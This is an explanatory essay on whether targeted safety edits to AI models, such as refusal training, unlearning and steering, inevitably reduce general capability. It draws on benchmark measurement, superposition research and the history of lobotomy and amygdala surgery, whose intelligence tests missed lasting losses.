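# Do targeted behavioral edits to AI models inevitably reduce general capability?

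## What a targeted edit is and how its cost is measured

A targeted edit is a change to an AI model meant to alter one behavior, or remove one body of knowledge, while leaving the rest of the model alone. Developers routinely make such edits when they train chatbots to decline requests for help with weapons, try to strip hazardous facts out of models that have already learned them, or put filters between a model and its users. A common worry is that making a model safer in one respect makes it somewhat worse at everything else. Papers on safety training call that loss the alignment tax or the safety tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when the tax is low.

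Medicine faced a similar question decades earlier. Surgeons and drug makers tried to suppress aggression in patients without damaging their ability to think, and they did not always succeed. Some of the damage also went undetected, as when intelligence tests missed the losses caused by frontal lobotomy. AI models raise the same two questions. Can one change a single behavior in a system whose parts do many jobs at once? If not, would the available tests reveal the harm?

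### Weights, activations and training

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units, called neurons, joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Roughly, the weights hold what the model has learned, and they stay fixed while people use it. When someone types a question, the software turns the text into numbers and passes them through the layers, and each neuron produces a temporary value, called an activation, that depends on that text.

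The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train a model's weights. In pretraining, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on less material, chosen more carefully. Developers might show the model examples of good answers, or reward some outputs and penalize others.

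At both stages, the training process finds internal patterns, called features, that help with the task. A feature might correspond to something like "this text is in French". Because nobody writes the model's knowledge in by hand or designs the system part by part, an engineer who wants to remove its knowledge of weapons chemistry has no line of code to delete.

### Where developers can intervene

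A targeted edit can change a model's weights. Refusal training does this by training the model further to decline harmful requests, and unlearning does it to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge. Every copy of the edited model then includes the change.

Developers can also steer a model, which means altering its activations while it runs and leaving its weights unchanged. They usually do this by adding a fixed list of numbers (a vector) to the activations at some layer, and the effect ends when they switch steering off.

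The remaining option is to work on the system around the model. A filter can block a harmful request before it reaches the model, or block an answer before it reaches the user. A fallback classifier detects restricted requests and sends them to a weaker model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* that external guards and steering add delay and complexity when the model is in use, whereas training the model itself often degrades its general abilities.

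A filter cannot damage the model's weights, but a user whose harmless chemistry question triggers it still gets a worse answer. Anyone who reports a loss in performance therefore has to state whether they tested the model alone or the whole product.

### Benchmarks and the capability cost

Developers measure ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a well-known benchmark, MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One question asks which damaged blood vessel explains a man's low blood calcium after surgery to remove his thyroid gland. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25 percent. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 43.9 percent, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated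 that experts would score 89.8 percent. Leading models now score above 90 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

With a benchmark in hand, the capability cost of an edit is easy to define:

capability cost = score before the edit − score after the edit

Sun and colleagues define the alignment tax as the pretrained model's score minus its score after safety training, so a negative tax means the score rose. *SAVeR²* (2026), which concerns models trained to reason at length before answering, applies the same idea to reasoning scores but counts no tax when the score holds steady or rises. *Alignment Pretraining* uses a broader definition that includes how hard a technique is to implement. That difficulty is a burden on the developer, so the difference in scores is the better measure of what happens to the model.

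The definition doesn't specify which test to use, and the measured loss can depend heavily on that choice. Suppose an edit to remove knowledge of chemical weapons lowers a model's college chemistry score from 80 to 40 and leaves its scores on the other 56 MMLU subjects unchanged. If every subject counts equally, the overall score falls by 40/57, or about 0.7 points. A developer who published only the overall score would be reporting accurately, but readers wouldn't see that the chemistry score had halved.

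*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) examined a method for rewriting individual facts in a model's weights by applying it thousands of times. Scores fell most on BoolQ, which relies on factual knowledge and reading comprehension. In the weaker models, scores held up comparatively well on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and XSTest, which checks whether a model declines harmless requests. But the XSTest score of Llama3-8B, the strongest model before editing, stayed level until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply.

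Small differences in benchmark scores are hard to interpret because scores can change even when the model hasn't. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation research, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) cite a study in which reformatting the prompts alone shifted GPT-3.5's accuracy by a median of 6.4 points across 53 tasks. They also cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. A reported drop of one point, with no error bar, could easily reflect no loss of capability. It could also hide a larger loss, since many popular benchmarks no longer separate strong models well.

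The cause of a drop in score can't be determined from the score alone. Besides damage to the underlying ability, Sun and colleagues list several possible causes, including the choice of training data, the settings of the training algorithm and the calibration of refusals. For example, a model that declines to answer a medical question can earn the same zero as one that has forgotten the answer, but reducing refusals would recover only the first model's answer.

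### Why spillover is to be expected

The main theoretical reason to expect collateral damage is that networks seem to store more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in networks small enough to inspect completely. One network had to represent five features as directions in a two-dimensional space. When the features occurred often, the network kept the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them in a pentagon.

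The pentagon arrangement causes interference between features. Neighboring arrows in a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. Pushing the activations one unit along one arrow therefore also raises the reading for each of its two neighbors by 0.31 and lowers the readings for the two arrows on the far side by 0.81. The network can filter out much of this interference, in part because rare features seldom occur together. But an edit may push in a direction, or with a force, that the network did not learn to filter during training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives this overlap as a reason why targeted editing is difficult, since a change along one direction also changes whatever overlaps with it.

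Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear what to generalize from their toy result to real networks. There is some mathematical reason for optimism, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles. Two unrelated features in a large model might therefore overlap so little that the interference would go unnoticed.

Related features are more worrying. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress records of which words appear together in passages of Wikipedia. Words that tend to occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", ended up with similar directions. This overlap helped the network because the presence of one word is evidence for the other. The clustering weakened as the network was given more room. If large models behave similarly,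 an edit aimed at one topic will disturb neighboring topics more than distant ones. These were small networks with an artificial task, so the result is a reason to look for this pattern in large models but is far from proof of it.

Overlap between safety and an ability does not by itself make a loss of ability unavoidable. The theory in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) assumes that safety and each ability correspond to directions inside the model. The tax rate for an ability, τ, is the squared cosine of the angle between its direction and the safety direction, so it is 0 at a right angle, 0.25 at 60 degrees and 1 when the two lie along the same line. A developer can spare the ability, at least for small changes, by pushing the model in a direction that improves safety but is at a right angle to the ability. The safety gain still available is √(1 − τ) of what an unconstrained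 push of the same size would achieve, or 87 percent at 60 degrees. It falls to zero only when the safety direction lies entirely within the space of abilities.

Shi and colleagues describe a small practical example of a clean edit, an experiment by Marks and colleagues on a classifier that had learned to guess people's professions from their gender. A person inspected 67 internal features and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. In the smaller of two models, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 24.4 to 76.0 percent, while switching off 55 random features changed nothing. The experiment covered one narrow task in a tiny model, but it shows that features in a shared network can sometimes be separate enough for a selective edit to improve performance.

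### Three claims inside "inevitably"

The statement that targeted edits inevitably reduce capability can mean quite different things, and people who disagree about it are often defending different versions.

The claim that edits inevitably reduce capability can mean that every edit lowers performance on some test. This is probably true but not very interesting, because any sizable change to a model will make some questions harder, and someone looking for a loss will always find one. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after changes unrelated to safety, scoring each question by the share of its rewordings that the model answered correctly. Switching on the reasoning mode of Qwen3, a family of open models, lowered average MMLU accuracy by only 3.0 points, but 32 percent of the questions became harder for the models and 25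 percent became easier.

A stronger claim is that nobody can make the loss of capability negligible. This claim matters most to a developer deciding whether to make an edit, and it is the easiest to refute. A single edit with a negligible loss, confirmed on a broad and sensitive set of tests, would show that at least that behavior is separable from general capability. Even a hundred edits with large losses would not prove the claim, because the next method might be better. Young's theory suggests that the answer varies from case to case. It splits the loss into a part that comes from real relationships in the data, which a bigger model does not remove, and a part that comes from crowding. The crowding part is roughly the number of unrelated abilities divided by the width of the model, so 40 such abilities in a model 4,096 dimensions wide would contribute about 1 percent. It shrinks as models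 grow wider, unless the number of abilities grows just as fast. Young offers this as a prediction to test by plotting the loss on each task against model width.

The remaining claim is that abilities close to the target suffer even when distant ones do not. This can be true when the overall loss of capability is near zero, as the invented chemistry example shows, and it is the claim we would expect to hold given the clustering that Prieto and colleagues found. Part of the difficulty here is one of definition and is unrelated to how networks store knowledge. Nerve agents and pesticides share much of their chemistry, so someone has to decide where the target ends before anyone can call a loss collateral.

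### How far the comparison with medicine goes

Surgeons and AI developers both intervene in systems that they do not fully understand and in which many functions depend on the same parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in the real world. Medical cases can therefore show how a selective intervention goes wrong, and how a serious loss can occur despite a reassuring test score.

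Brain surgery cases can't be used to estimate how likely a targeted edit is to reduce a language model's general capability. Artificial neurons only loosely resemble brain cells, and the way a brain arranges its functions doesn't settle how a language model arranges its own. Mistakes are also much easier to undo in a model, because a developer can copy it, edit the copy, run thousands of questions on both versions and discard the copy if the result is poor. A surgeon has no duplicate of the patient to compare with and can't restore removed tissue. Developers routinely alternate between training and testing until a model meets their requirements. Researchers can also train a model from the start so that one domain can be removed later, which allows a controlled test of entanglement (the sharing of internal structure between what one wants to change and what one wants to keep).

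Before a developer publishes a model's weights, a failed edit wastes some computing time, whereas failed surgery can kill the patient. This advantage ends once anyone can download the weights, because nobody can recall the copies and any flaw the tests missed stays in circulation.

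## Frontal lobotomy and the losses that intelligence tests missed

In a frontal lobotomy, surgeons cut nerve fibers connecting the front of the brain to the rest of it, hoping to relieve severe mental illness. They performed the operation from the late 1930s until tranquilizers such as chlorpromazine became available. Many patients became calmer, and the intelligence tests of the day mostly showed no lasting loss. But doctors came to see placidity and a lack of initiative as typical effects of the operation, and a maze test eventually showed a lasting deficit.

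### The operation

The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz and the surgeon Almeida Lima performed the first operation in November 1935. According to *Against the Current* (Leblanc, 2019), a history of the surgeon Wilder Penfield's opposition to the practice, they drilled a hole in the skull on each side of the midline and pushed a blunt needle through the frontal cortex, the outer layer of the brain behind the forehead. They then injected alcohol to destroy the white matter beneath it, the fibers that link the frontal cortex to other areas of cortex and to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. They soon replaced the alcohol with a leucotome, a rod with a wire loop at its tip, which Lima inserted up to four times through each hole and turned in a full circle.

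By April 1936 the two men had published a series of papers on their first 20 patients. Moniz called the procedure "a simple operation, always safe" in *Prefrontal Leucotomy in the Treatment of Mental Disorders* (1937). The Americans Walter Freeman and James Watts had begun using it in September 1936. They soon changed the method, inserting a thin, spatula-like instrument through holes lower down on the sides of the head and sweeping it up and down through the white matter. They named their version lobotomy. Other surgeons removed patches of the cortex itself, a procedure called topectomy. Moniz shared a Nobel Prize in 1949. Surgeons performed an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 operations in the United States, according to Cosmos' *Antonio Egas Moniz the man who perfected the lobotomy*.

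Accounts of how Moniz got the idea often include an experiment on two chimpanzees, though Leblanc doubts that it inspired him, since Moniz had been thinking about the frontal lobes for years. John Fulton and Carlyle Jacobsen of Yale University trained the animals on a task that required remembering something over a short delay. After surgery on their frontal lobes, both chimpanzees made many errors, but their tempers changed in opposite ways. Before the operation, one of them, Becky, threw herself on the floor and screamed or soiled herself when the task went badly. *Neurosurgery for mental disorder past and present* describes her as calm afterwards, taking part without difficulty and seeming not to notice her errors. The other, Lucie, had done well before her operation but had frequent tantrums after it.

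### Who had the operation and what it seemed to achieve

Surgeons operated on people with a wide range of psychiatric illnesses, not only on violent patients. Swayze's 1995 review, *Frontal Leukotomy and Related Psychosurgical Procedures in the Era Before Antipsychotics (1935-1954)*, found many early studies that reported considerable benefit in at least a third of patients. Those studies had no control groups, so some of these patients might have improved without surgery.

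*A Progress Study of Lobotomized and Control Patients* makes that explanation less likely for people who had been ill for a long time. It followed lobotomized patients and a control group, most of whom had already spent more than two years in hospital. Over the next two years, only 3 percent of the controls improved significantly, and only 2 percent could leave the hospital. The operation probably changed something in the lobotomized patients. But a patient may improve enough to go home because he has stopped shouting and hitting people, which is little evidence of how well he thinks.

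### What the tests found

The psychologist Ward Halstead devised an "impairment index" to measure damage to what he called biological intelligence. In *Prefrontal Lobotomy* (1946), he and his colleagues applied it to eight patients before and after the operation, and to a ninth only afterwards. Several patients were already impaired before surgery, and the operation did not consistently change the degree of impairment. The index could detect some frontal damage, since people who had lost whole sections of frontal lobe had high impairment scores. Halstead and his colleagues inferred that the abilities it measured depended on the cortex, which lobotomy left mostly in place.

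Eight patients is a very small sample for a finding of no change. If the operation had no effect and each patient was equally likely to score a little better or a little worse, the chance of at least seven out of eight getting worse would be 9 in 256, or 3.5 percent. A researcher would therefore need to see about that many declines before ruling out luck. But if lobotomy made three patients in four worse, seven or more of the eight would decline only about 37 percent of the time, so a study of this size would usually miss the harm. Halstead and his colleagues wrote cautiously that lobotomy "may not" increase impairment and that little was known about its effects on behavior.

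The Columbia-Greystone project was much larger. In 1947 its researchers studied 48 patients, half of whom had operations, mostly topectomies in various parts of the frontal cortex. The other half served as controls, who were anesthetized and had blood drawn to account for the effects of anesthesia and extra attention. Lansdell (1950), in *The Effect of Brain Damage on Rat Intelligence*, summarizes the project's 1949 report as finding no evidence of permanent change in any intellectual function. Lansdell contrasts this with Halstead's conclusion, based on people who had lost frontal tissue to tumor surgery, that the frontal lobes were "the organs of civilization". Experts in 1950 disagreed about whether the frontal lobes mattered to intelligence at all.

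The psychologist Donald Hebb found a similar pattern in Montreal when he tested six people from whom Penfield had removed large parts of one frontal lobe. He hoped to relate the amount of tissue lost to the fall in IQ, but according to Leblanc he couldn't, because every patient's results had either improved or stayed in the normal range. Hebb did notice that the patients had trouble organizing and directing their own behavior, and that one woman had become mildly disinhibited.

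### How a score can stay level while an ability falls

One possible explanation is practice. People usually do better the second time they take a test because they have seen similar questions before. Suppose a patient scores 90 before surgery, and on the retest familiarity raises the score by 5 points while the effects of the operation lower it by 5. The patient scores 90 again, so the surgeon reports no loss.

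The second Columbia-Greystone project dealt with this by giving each test twice before the operation. In the example, the patient would score 90 and then 95 before surgery, so the 90 afterward would show up as a drop. Testing twice also makes the baseline less sensitive to a single unusually bad day. Earlier comparisons had usually relied on at most one test before surgery. Mettler (1999), a reissue of the volume on this second project, also includes a follow-up of the original patients two years after their operations.

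Practice explains the first project's results less well, because the unoperated patients could benefit from it too, so any difference between the groups should still have been visible. But six of the unoperated patients later had lobotomies, which left at most 18 for longer comparisons. The surgeons had also spread the operations over several areas of cortex. If a quarter of the operations affected an area needed for some skill and lowered those patients' scores by 8 points each, the operated group's average would fall by only 2.

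Illness before surgery can also hide a loss. A patient who hears voices or refuses to cooperate will score below his real ability. If surgery calms him, he may attend to the questions, and his score can rise even though the operation caused damage. Halstead's patients who were impaired before surgery also had less room to get worse on the index.

One of Penfield's patients, K.M., shows how large an effect like this might be. K.M. had fractured his skull at 16 and developed severe epilepsy. He became violent, stubborn and destructive, and seemed to enjoy frightening his neighbors. When he was 27, Penfield removed about a third of his frontal lobes by mass, including the scar. Two months later his IQ had risen from 83 to 94. Loring and Meador (2006), in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*, point out that the second IQ test was a different form with no vocabulary section, and that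 practice probably helped raise his score on another test from 63 to 71. They still see no sign of a significant decline. K.M. later served in the army until a seizure ended his service, and six years after the operation he was one of the more popular people in his village.

K.M. is the best case here for the view that surgeons could control violence without harming intelligence. But Penfield attributed the improvement to the end of the epileptic activity, which had been disrupting healthy tissue nearby, and not to the removal of tissue itself. Most lobotomy patients had no scar to remove, and their surgeons cut fibers that, as far as anyone could tell, were healthy.

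### The maze test

The Porteus maze test consists of printed mazes of increasing difficulty. The person traces a route with a pencil and fails by entering a blind alley, so looking ahead helps. Aaron Smith gave the test to patients with schizophrenia eight years after their topectomies and found that they still had deficits (*Changes in Porteus Maze Scores of Brain-Operated Schizophrenics After an Eight-Year Interval*, 1960). *Porteus Maze Changes After Psychosurgery* (1962), a summary of results from the maze test, describes it as the test most sensitive to frontal brain damage. It adds that Smith's study might be the last on the subject, since hardly any hospitals were still doing such operations.

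The eight-year gap rules out temporary swelling and confusion after surgery as causes of lower scores. It may also reduce the practice effect, because someone who took a test three times in one year will have forgotten much of it eight years later. A short follow-up can therefore pick up a temporary loss or miss a permanent one that practice hides. But over eight years, schizophrenia and long hospital stays can also lower scores.

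Lansdell's account of how the French psychologist Alfred Binet designed the first modern intelligence test suggests why a maze would reveal something that an IQ test did not. In such a test, the examiner asks a short question, such as "Name the months of the year", and the person passes or fails it almost at once. The examiner chooses each problem and decides when to go on to the next. The person never has to decide what to do, keep to a plan for an afternoon or notice that the plan is going wrong, while a maze requires at least a little of this.

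Some psychologists at the time suspected that the tests were too narrow. Lansdell mentions David Wechsler, the author of another widely used intelligence test, who argued in 1950 that traits such as curiosity and impulse contribute to intelligent behavior and should be part of any general measure of it.

### Lost planning and initiative

In December 1928, Penfield removed a tumor from his sister's brain, along with most of her right frontal lobe. She recovered quickly and, as he put it, "discharged her duties as mother and wife". In 1930 he presented her case as one without any frontal deficit, but by 1932 he reported that she had fallen short of her own standard in running the household because she could no longer plan properly. Her tumor had spread to the other side of the brain and kept growing until it killed her, so it is unclear how much of the change the surgery caused.

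Another patient, W.B., had an operation almost as extensive in 1929 to stop his seizures. He had no complaints and felt much more controlled in situations that used to make him hostile. A clinical examination showed nothing abnormal. His father, who was also his only employer, told Penfield that his son had "never had a job that I didn't get for him". Penfield concluded that W.B. had lost much of his initiative. The father was describing the whole period since the original head injury, though, so some of the loss probably came before the operation.

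Doctors had overlooked this kind of change before, in the case of Phineas Gage, the American railway foreman who survived an iron bar through his skull in 1848. Two years later a Harvard surgeon pronounced him "quite recovered in faculties of body and mind". Gage's own doctor did not publish a full account of the change in his character until 1868. In the meantime, according to Loring and Meador, American medical journals cited the case 14 times without mentioning any impairment of behavior.

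### A patient who passed every test

The clearest case involved tumor surgery, not a lobotomy. In 1985, the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described E.V.R., a successful accountant who was 35 when surgeons removed a large tumor pressing on both frontal lobes. The operation damaged the underside of the lobes and the lower part of their inner surfaces.

He went back to work after three months. Loring and Meador recount that he then quit his job to go into a building business with a man his old employer had fired, and lost all his savings. Several later employers dismissed him for lateness and disorganization. His wife left him, and a second marriage also ended in divorce. Some days he did nothing but shave and wash his hair. He agonized over small purchases and refused to throw away dead houseplants, six broken fans and five broken television sets.

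Two years after the surgery he had a verbal IQ of 120, higher than about nine people in ten, and a nonverbal IQ of 108. His memory score was 140. He also did well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to look for frontal damage. The person taking it has to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and adapt when the examiner changes it without warning. One evaluation concluded that his difficulties were emotional and that psychotherapy could help.

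The explanations that might account for the lobotomy results do not work well for E.V.R. He had no psychosis, two years is a reasonable follow-up, and practice might add a few points to an IQ score but would hardly produce a 120. Examiners also tested his judgment by describing social and ethical problems to him, and he gave sensible answers. He knew what a person ought to do but failed to do it when the situation was his own. Even good questions from an examiner would not have revealed this loss.

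This is a worse problem for the tester than the averaging described earlier. A halved chemistry score hidden in the mean of 57 subjects can still be found in the full list of scores, but E.V.R.'s loss appeared nowhere in his scores because none of the tests measured it. He is only one patient, and a memorable one, so his case shows that such a loss can occur but not how often lobotomy caused it.

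### Whether the site of the cut mattered

By the early 1950s some researchers thought surgeons could avoid intellectual impairment by cutting in the right place. The book review *Brain Metabolism and Cerebral Disorders* quotes Fulton, of the chimpanzee experiments, as recommending different operations for different patients. For depressed or underactive patients he suggested operating on the orbital surface, the underside of the frontal lobe above the eyes, where he believed surgery caused no intellectual impairment. He thought some impairment "inevitably follows" damage to the outer side of the lobe or its connections. For aggressive and overactive patients he proposed either removing part of the cingulate gyrus, a fold on the inner face of each hemisphere, or a topectomy of cortical areas 9 and 10. Area 9 extends onto the outer side of the lobe, so by Fulton's own account the topectomy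 probably caused some impairment.

Later evidence partly supports him. *Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder and Ventromedial Frontal Lesions* (1998) examined people who had undergone frontal surgery for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Those with damage on the upper outer side of the lobe had memory problems, slowed attention and lower nonverbal IQ. But every patient scored below normal on card sorting, wherever the damage was. Their disorder may explain some of that, though it is less likely to explain the difference between sites of damage.

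Fulton's confidence about the orbital surface is harder to accept. E.V.R.'s surgeons had damaged that area, and his intelligence scores were excellent. A surgeon who chose where to cut by looking for the smallest fall in IQ could have chosen the same area, and the tests would not have shown the risk to a patient's savings, jobs or marriages.

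## Amygdala and hypothalamus surgery for violent patients

While some surgeons searched for a safer part of the frontal lobe to cut, others turned to small targets deep in the brain. For violent patients, these were mainly the amygdala, an almond-shaped group of cells inside each temporal lobe (the part of the brain behind the temple), and the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps control hormones and the body's reaction to threats. Amygdalotomy is the surgical destruction of the amygdala. Many patients became less violent after surgery, at least for a time, and most of the groups researchers tested kept their learning, language and intelligence. But the evidence comes mainly from small groups without controls. When surgeons removed tissue a little farther back, some patients lost the ability to form new memories while their IQ stayed normal.

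### From monkey experiments to the amygdala

In the late 1930s, Heinrich Klüver and Paul Bucy removed both temporal lobes from rhesus monkeys. Aggressive animals became tame and seemed to lose their fear. They also put all sorts of objects in their mouths, had trouble recognizing things by sight and showed abnormal sexual behavior. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) mentions that Terzian and Dalle Ore saw comparable changes in perception, memory and sexual behavior after the same operation in humans.

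No doctor could offer that as a treatment. But the temporal lobe is large, and the tameness might have come from a different part of it than the other changes. The neurosurgeon William Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner had some evidence for this. Scoville had removed only the inner side of both temporal lobes in their patients, leaving the outer cortex intact. The patients had no trouble with perception, even on visual tests sensitive to damage in the outer cortex.

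Fountas, Smith and Lee's *Bilateral stereotactic amygdalotomy for self-mutilation disorder* credits the Japanese surgeon Narabayashi with introducing amygdalotomy for severe aggression in 1961 and counts more than 500 published cases since then. In 1962 another Japanese surgeon, Keiji Sano, described destroying the rear inner part of the hypothalamus. He called this "sedative neurosurgery", which suggests a broader calming effect than just removing aggression.

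### H.M. and the tissue behind the amygdala

Scoville had already shown that the results of such an operation could depend greatly on where it stopped. His patient H.M. was 27 and had epileptic seizures so severe that he couldn't work. In September 1953 Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, back to 8 cm from their tips. This took out the amygdala and probably the front two-thirds of the hippocampus, a curved structure just behind it.

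H.M.'s seizures became less disabling, and his family noticed no change in his personality. His IQ rose from 104 to 112, perhaps because he was less drowsy. But he could no longer recognize the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom. At home, his mother had to tell him where the lawn mower was, even though he might have used it the day before. Half an hour after eating lunch in front of Milner, he couldn't remember having eaten. Nearly 20 months after the operation, he gave his age as 27 and the date as March 1953.

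This loss doesn't show up on IQ tests because a person can answer most of the questions from old knowledge or by briefly keeping a few things in mind. H.M. could still do both. He could remember a three-digit number for several minutes if nobody distracted him. Milner detected the loss with a separate memory test, which gives a "memory quotient" on roughly the same scale as IQ.

D.C., a doctor with paranoid schizophrenia, is closer to the violent patients whom later surgeons treated. He had been combative for four years and had tried to kill his wife. In 1954 Scoville removed the inner temporal lobes to about 5.5 cm and also cut beneath the underside of the frontal lobes. D.C. became friendly and his aggression did not return, so his doctors considered him "markedly improved". Staff noted that he seemed confused and couldn't find his bed, but nobody at that hospital gave him a psychological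 examination. When Milner met him 20 months after surgery, he had an IQ of 122, but he told her that he had arrived the night before, when he had actually been there for six weeks.

Scoville and Milner obtained both scores for six patients with removals on both sides:

| Patient | Approximate length removed | IQ | Memory quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.M. | 8 cm | 112 | 67 |
| M.B. | 8 cm | 78 | 60 |
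| D.C. | 5.5 cm | 122 | 70 |
| A.Z. | 5 cm | 96 | 84 |
| M.R. | 5 cm | 123 | 81 |
| I.S. | 4 cm | 122 | 125 |

Surgery removed I.S.'s amygdala and the tissue around it but spared her hippocampus. Her memory was excellent, and she had the best psychiatric result of the group, although an accident during surgery damaged her midbrain and left her clumsy. Another patient, whose surgery extended only about half a centimeter farther, had a mild memory impairment. These distances are estimates, and without autopsies Scoville and Milner couldn't be sure what had been removed. Still, I.S.'s case suggests that a surgeon can destroy the amygdala without destroying memory, provided the damage extends no farther.

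### How surgeons make a small lesion

Stereotactic surgery makes it easier to stop the instrument in the right place. The surgeon fixes a rigid frame to the patient's skull, which gives every point inside the head a set of coordinates, and works out the target's coordinates from brain images and an atlas. The surgeon then passes a thin electrode through a small hole in the skull and heats its tip. The heat kills the tissue around the tip but leaves most of the tissue along the electrode's path intact.

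*Clinical and physiological effects of stereotaxic bilateral amygdalotomy for intractable aggression* (Lee, Bechara and colleagues, 1998) describes two operations from the late 1980s. The surgeons chose two points on each side, between 18 and 25 mm from the midline. At each point they held the electrode at 80°C for 90 seconds at each of three depths, 4 mm apart, making 12 burns per patient. The lesions were about 15 mm across and destroyed all or nearly all of the amygdala on both sides.

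These lesions were small compared with a lobotomy, but they still removed a whole structure and all its functions. Jiménez Ponce (2019) made narrower lesions, destroying only the central nucleus of the amygdala and part of the hypothalamus, and only on one side, to prevent the functional problems that other surgeons had reported after damage to both sides. Aggression fell significantly over 36 months of follow-up. The most frequent side effect was drowsiness, and some patients became less sexually active. The drowsiness makes the result harder to interpret, because a sleepy patient may attack fewer people even if the urge to attack is just as strong.

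### Results in larger groups

A 2008 literature search found 13 series of more than five patients who had stereotactic amygdalotomies for aggression or other behavioral disorders. Aggression improved in 33 to 100 percent of patients, depending on the series. Complication rates ranged from 0 to 42 percent, and in the worst series 3.8 percent of patients died. Most series reported that learning, language and intellect were intact. The early improvement usually lasted, though few surgeons had followed their patients for long.

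The ranges are so wide that an average would mean little. Some of the spread is probably due to chance. If the true complication rate were 20 percent, a surgeon who operated on six patients would see no complications about one time in four. The surgeons also chose different patients and judged improvement in different ways.

A more basic problem is that these series, like the early lobotomy studies, had no control groups. Families and hospitals tend to agree to brain surgery when a patient is at his worst, so some improvement is likely even without the operation. Staff who know about the operation may also report improvement because they expect it.

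*Stereotactic amygdaloidotomy for aggressive behaviour*, one of the less favourable series, covers 18 patients with severe aggression or self-mutilation. Nine had improved after a year, but only seven kept the improvement through longer follow-up. Four patients who had never had epilepsy developed convulsions, and one of them was left with mild weakness on one side of the body. The one-year improvement rate was 50 percent, but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 74 percent.

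The finding of intact intellect has the same weakness as Halstead's lobotomy results, because patients who score badly on tests before surgery have little room to get worse. *Exploring the brain through posterior hypothalamus surgery for aggressive behavior* (Rizzi, Trezza and colleagues, 2017) describes pathological aggression as common in people with intellectual disability. Most of Scoville and Milner's psychotic patients were too disturbed before surgery for detailed testing.

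### Two patients followed for years

The two patients in the operations described above, R.L. and D.B.B., show what a single figure for improvement can leave out. Both had survived encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, and later developed rages that nine years of drug treatment failed to control. Both went into institutions at 13.

R.L. had surgery at 19. Before it, he averaged seven assaults a month. Lee and colleagues give the following course:

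- In the first year after surgery he had one documented assault.
- In the second year he averaged five a month.
- Over the next several years he averaged about one every two months.

The fall was almost 99 percent if only the first year after surgery is counted, and 29 percent if only the second is. In 1997 R.L. moved from the state hospital to a personal care home, where he had lived for seven months without an assault when Lee and colleagues wrote their paper.

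D.B.B., who was 21, had been attacking people once or twice a week. Nothing changed for three months after surgery. Then his tantrums became rarer and milder, and for years his caretakers reported hardly any assaults. About once a week, though, he did something impulsive, such as running away, drinking compulsively or spending all his money as soon as he got it. In late 1996 he attacked the supervisor of his care home, stopping only when other residents restrained him. The supervisor was in a coma for several days and lost an eye. Lee and colleagues call D.B.B.'s operation a failure.

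They also measured arousal by how well the skin on the patients' hands conducted electricity, which rises with sweating. Before surgery the two patients averaged 1.05 and 1.70 microsiemens, against a normal range of roughly 0.1 to 0.6. R.L.'s arousal during stressful tasks fell within five days of surgery. Before the operation he still reacted to a harmless tone after 60 repetitions, but afterwards he stopped within 14. D.B.B.'s arousal hadn't fallen significantly after five months, but it had after eight years.

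These results fit only loosely with the common view that the amygdala helps trigger the fight-or-flight response and that surgery calms people by weakening that response. D.B.B.'s tantrums began to fade in the fourth month, before any significant fall in his arousal, and his worst assault came years later. The tests at eight years also followed a slightly different procedure.

In repeated examinations, researchers found no significant change in either man's intelligence, memory, language, perception or complex problem solving. This is better evidence than most series offer because it covers many abilities over several years. The evidence on emotion is more limited, because the arousal recordings and counts of outbursts measure how strongly someone reacts, but not how well he understands other people's feelings or makes decisions with his own money. We can't tell whether D.B.B.'s spending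 reflected a loss of judgment caused by surgery, because he had severe problems with impulse control before it and nobody had recorded how he handled money then.

### The dispute over "Violence and the Brain"

Amygdalotomy was already politically controversial by the time of these two operations. In 1967, the neurosurgeons Vernon Mark and William Sweet and the psychiatrist Frank Ervin published a letter on brain disease and urban riots, suggesting that diagnosing and operating on some people might help prevent such violence. Mark and Ervin returned to the idea in their 1970 book *Violence and the Brain*.

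Much of the book was about a narrower subject, the treatment of individual patients. Cérebro & Mente's *Modern Psychosurgery* explains that Mark and Ervin treated patients whose sudden violence seemed to come from an overactive spot in the limbic system, a set of connected structures involved in emotion that includes the amygdala. They implanted thin electrodes to find the diseased tissue before destroying any of it. Even if this helped a person with epilepsy and sudden rages, that would give little reason to expect surgery to prevent riots, which can involve thousands of people with healthy brains.

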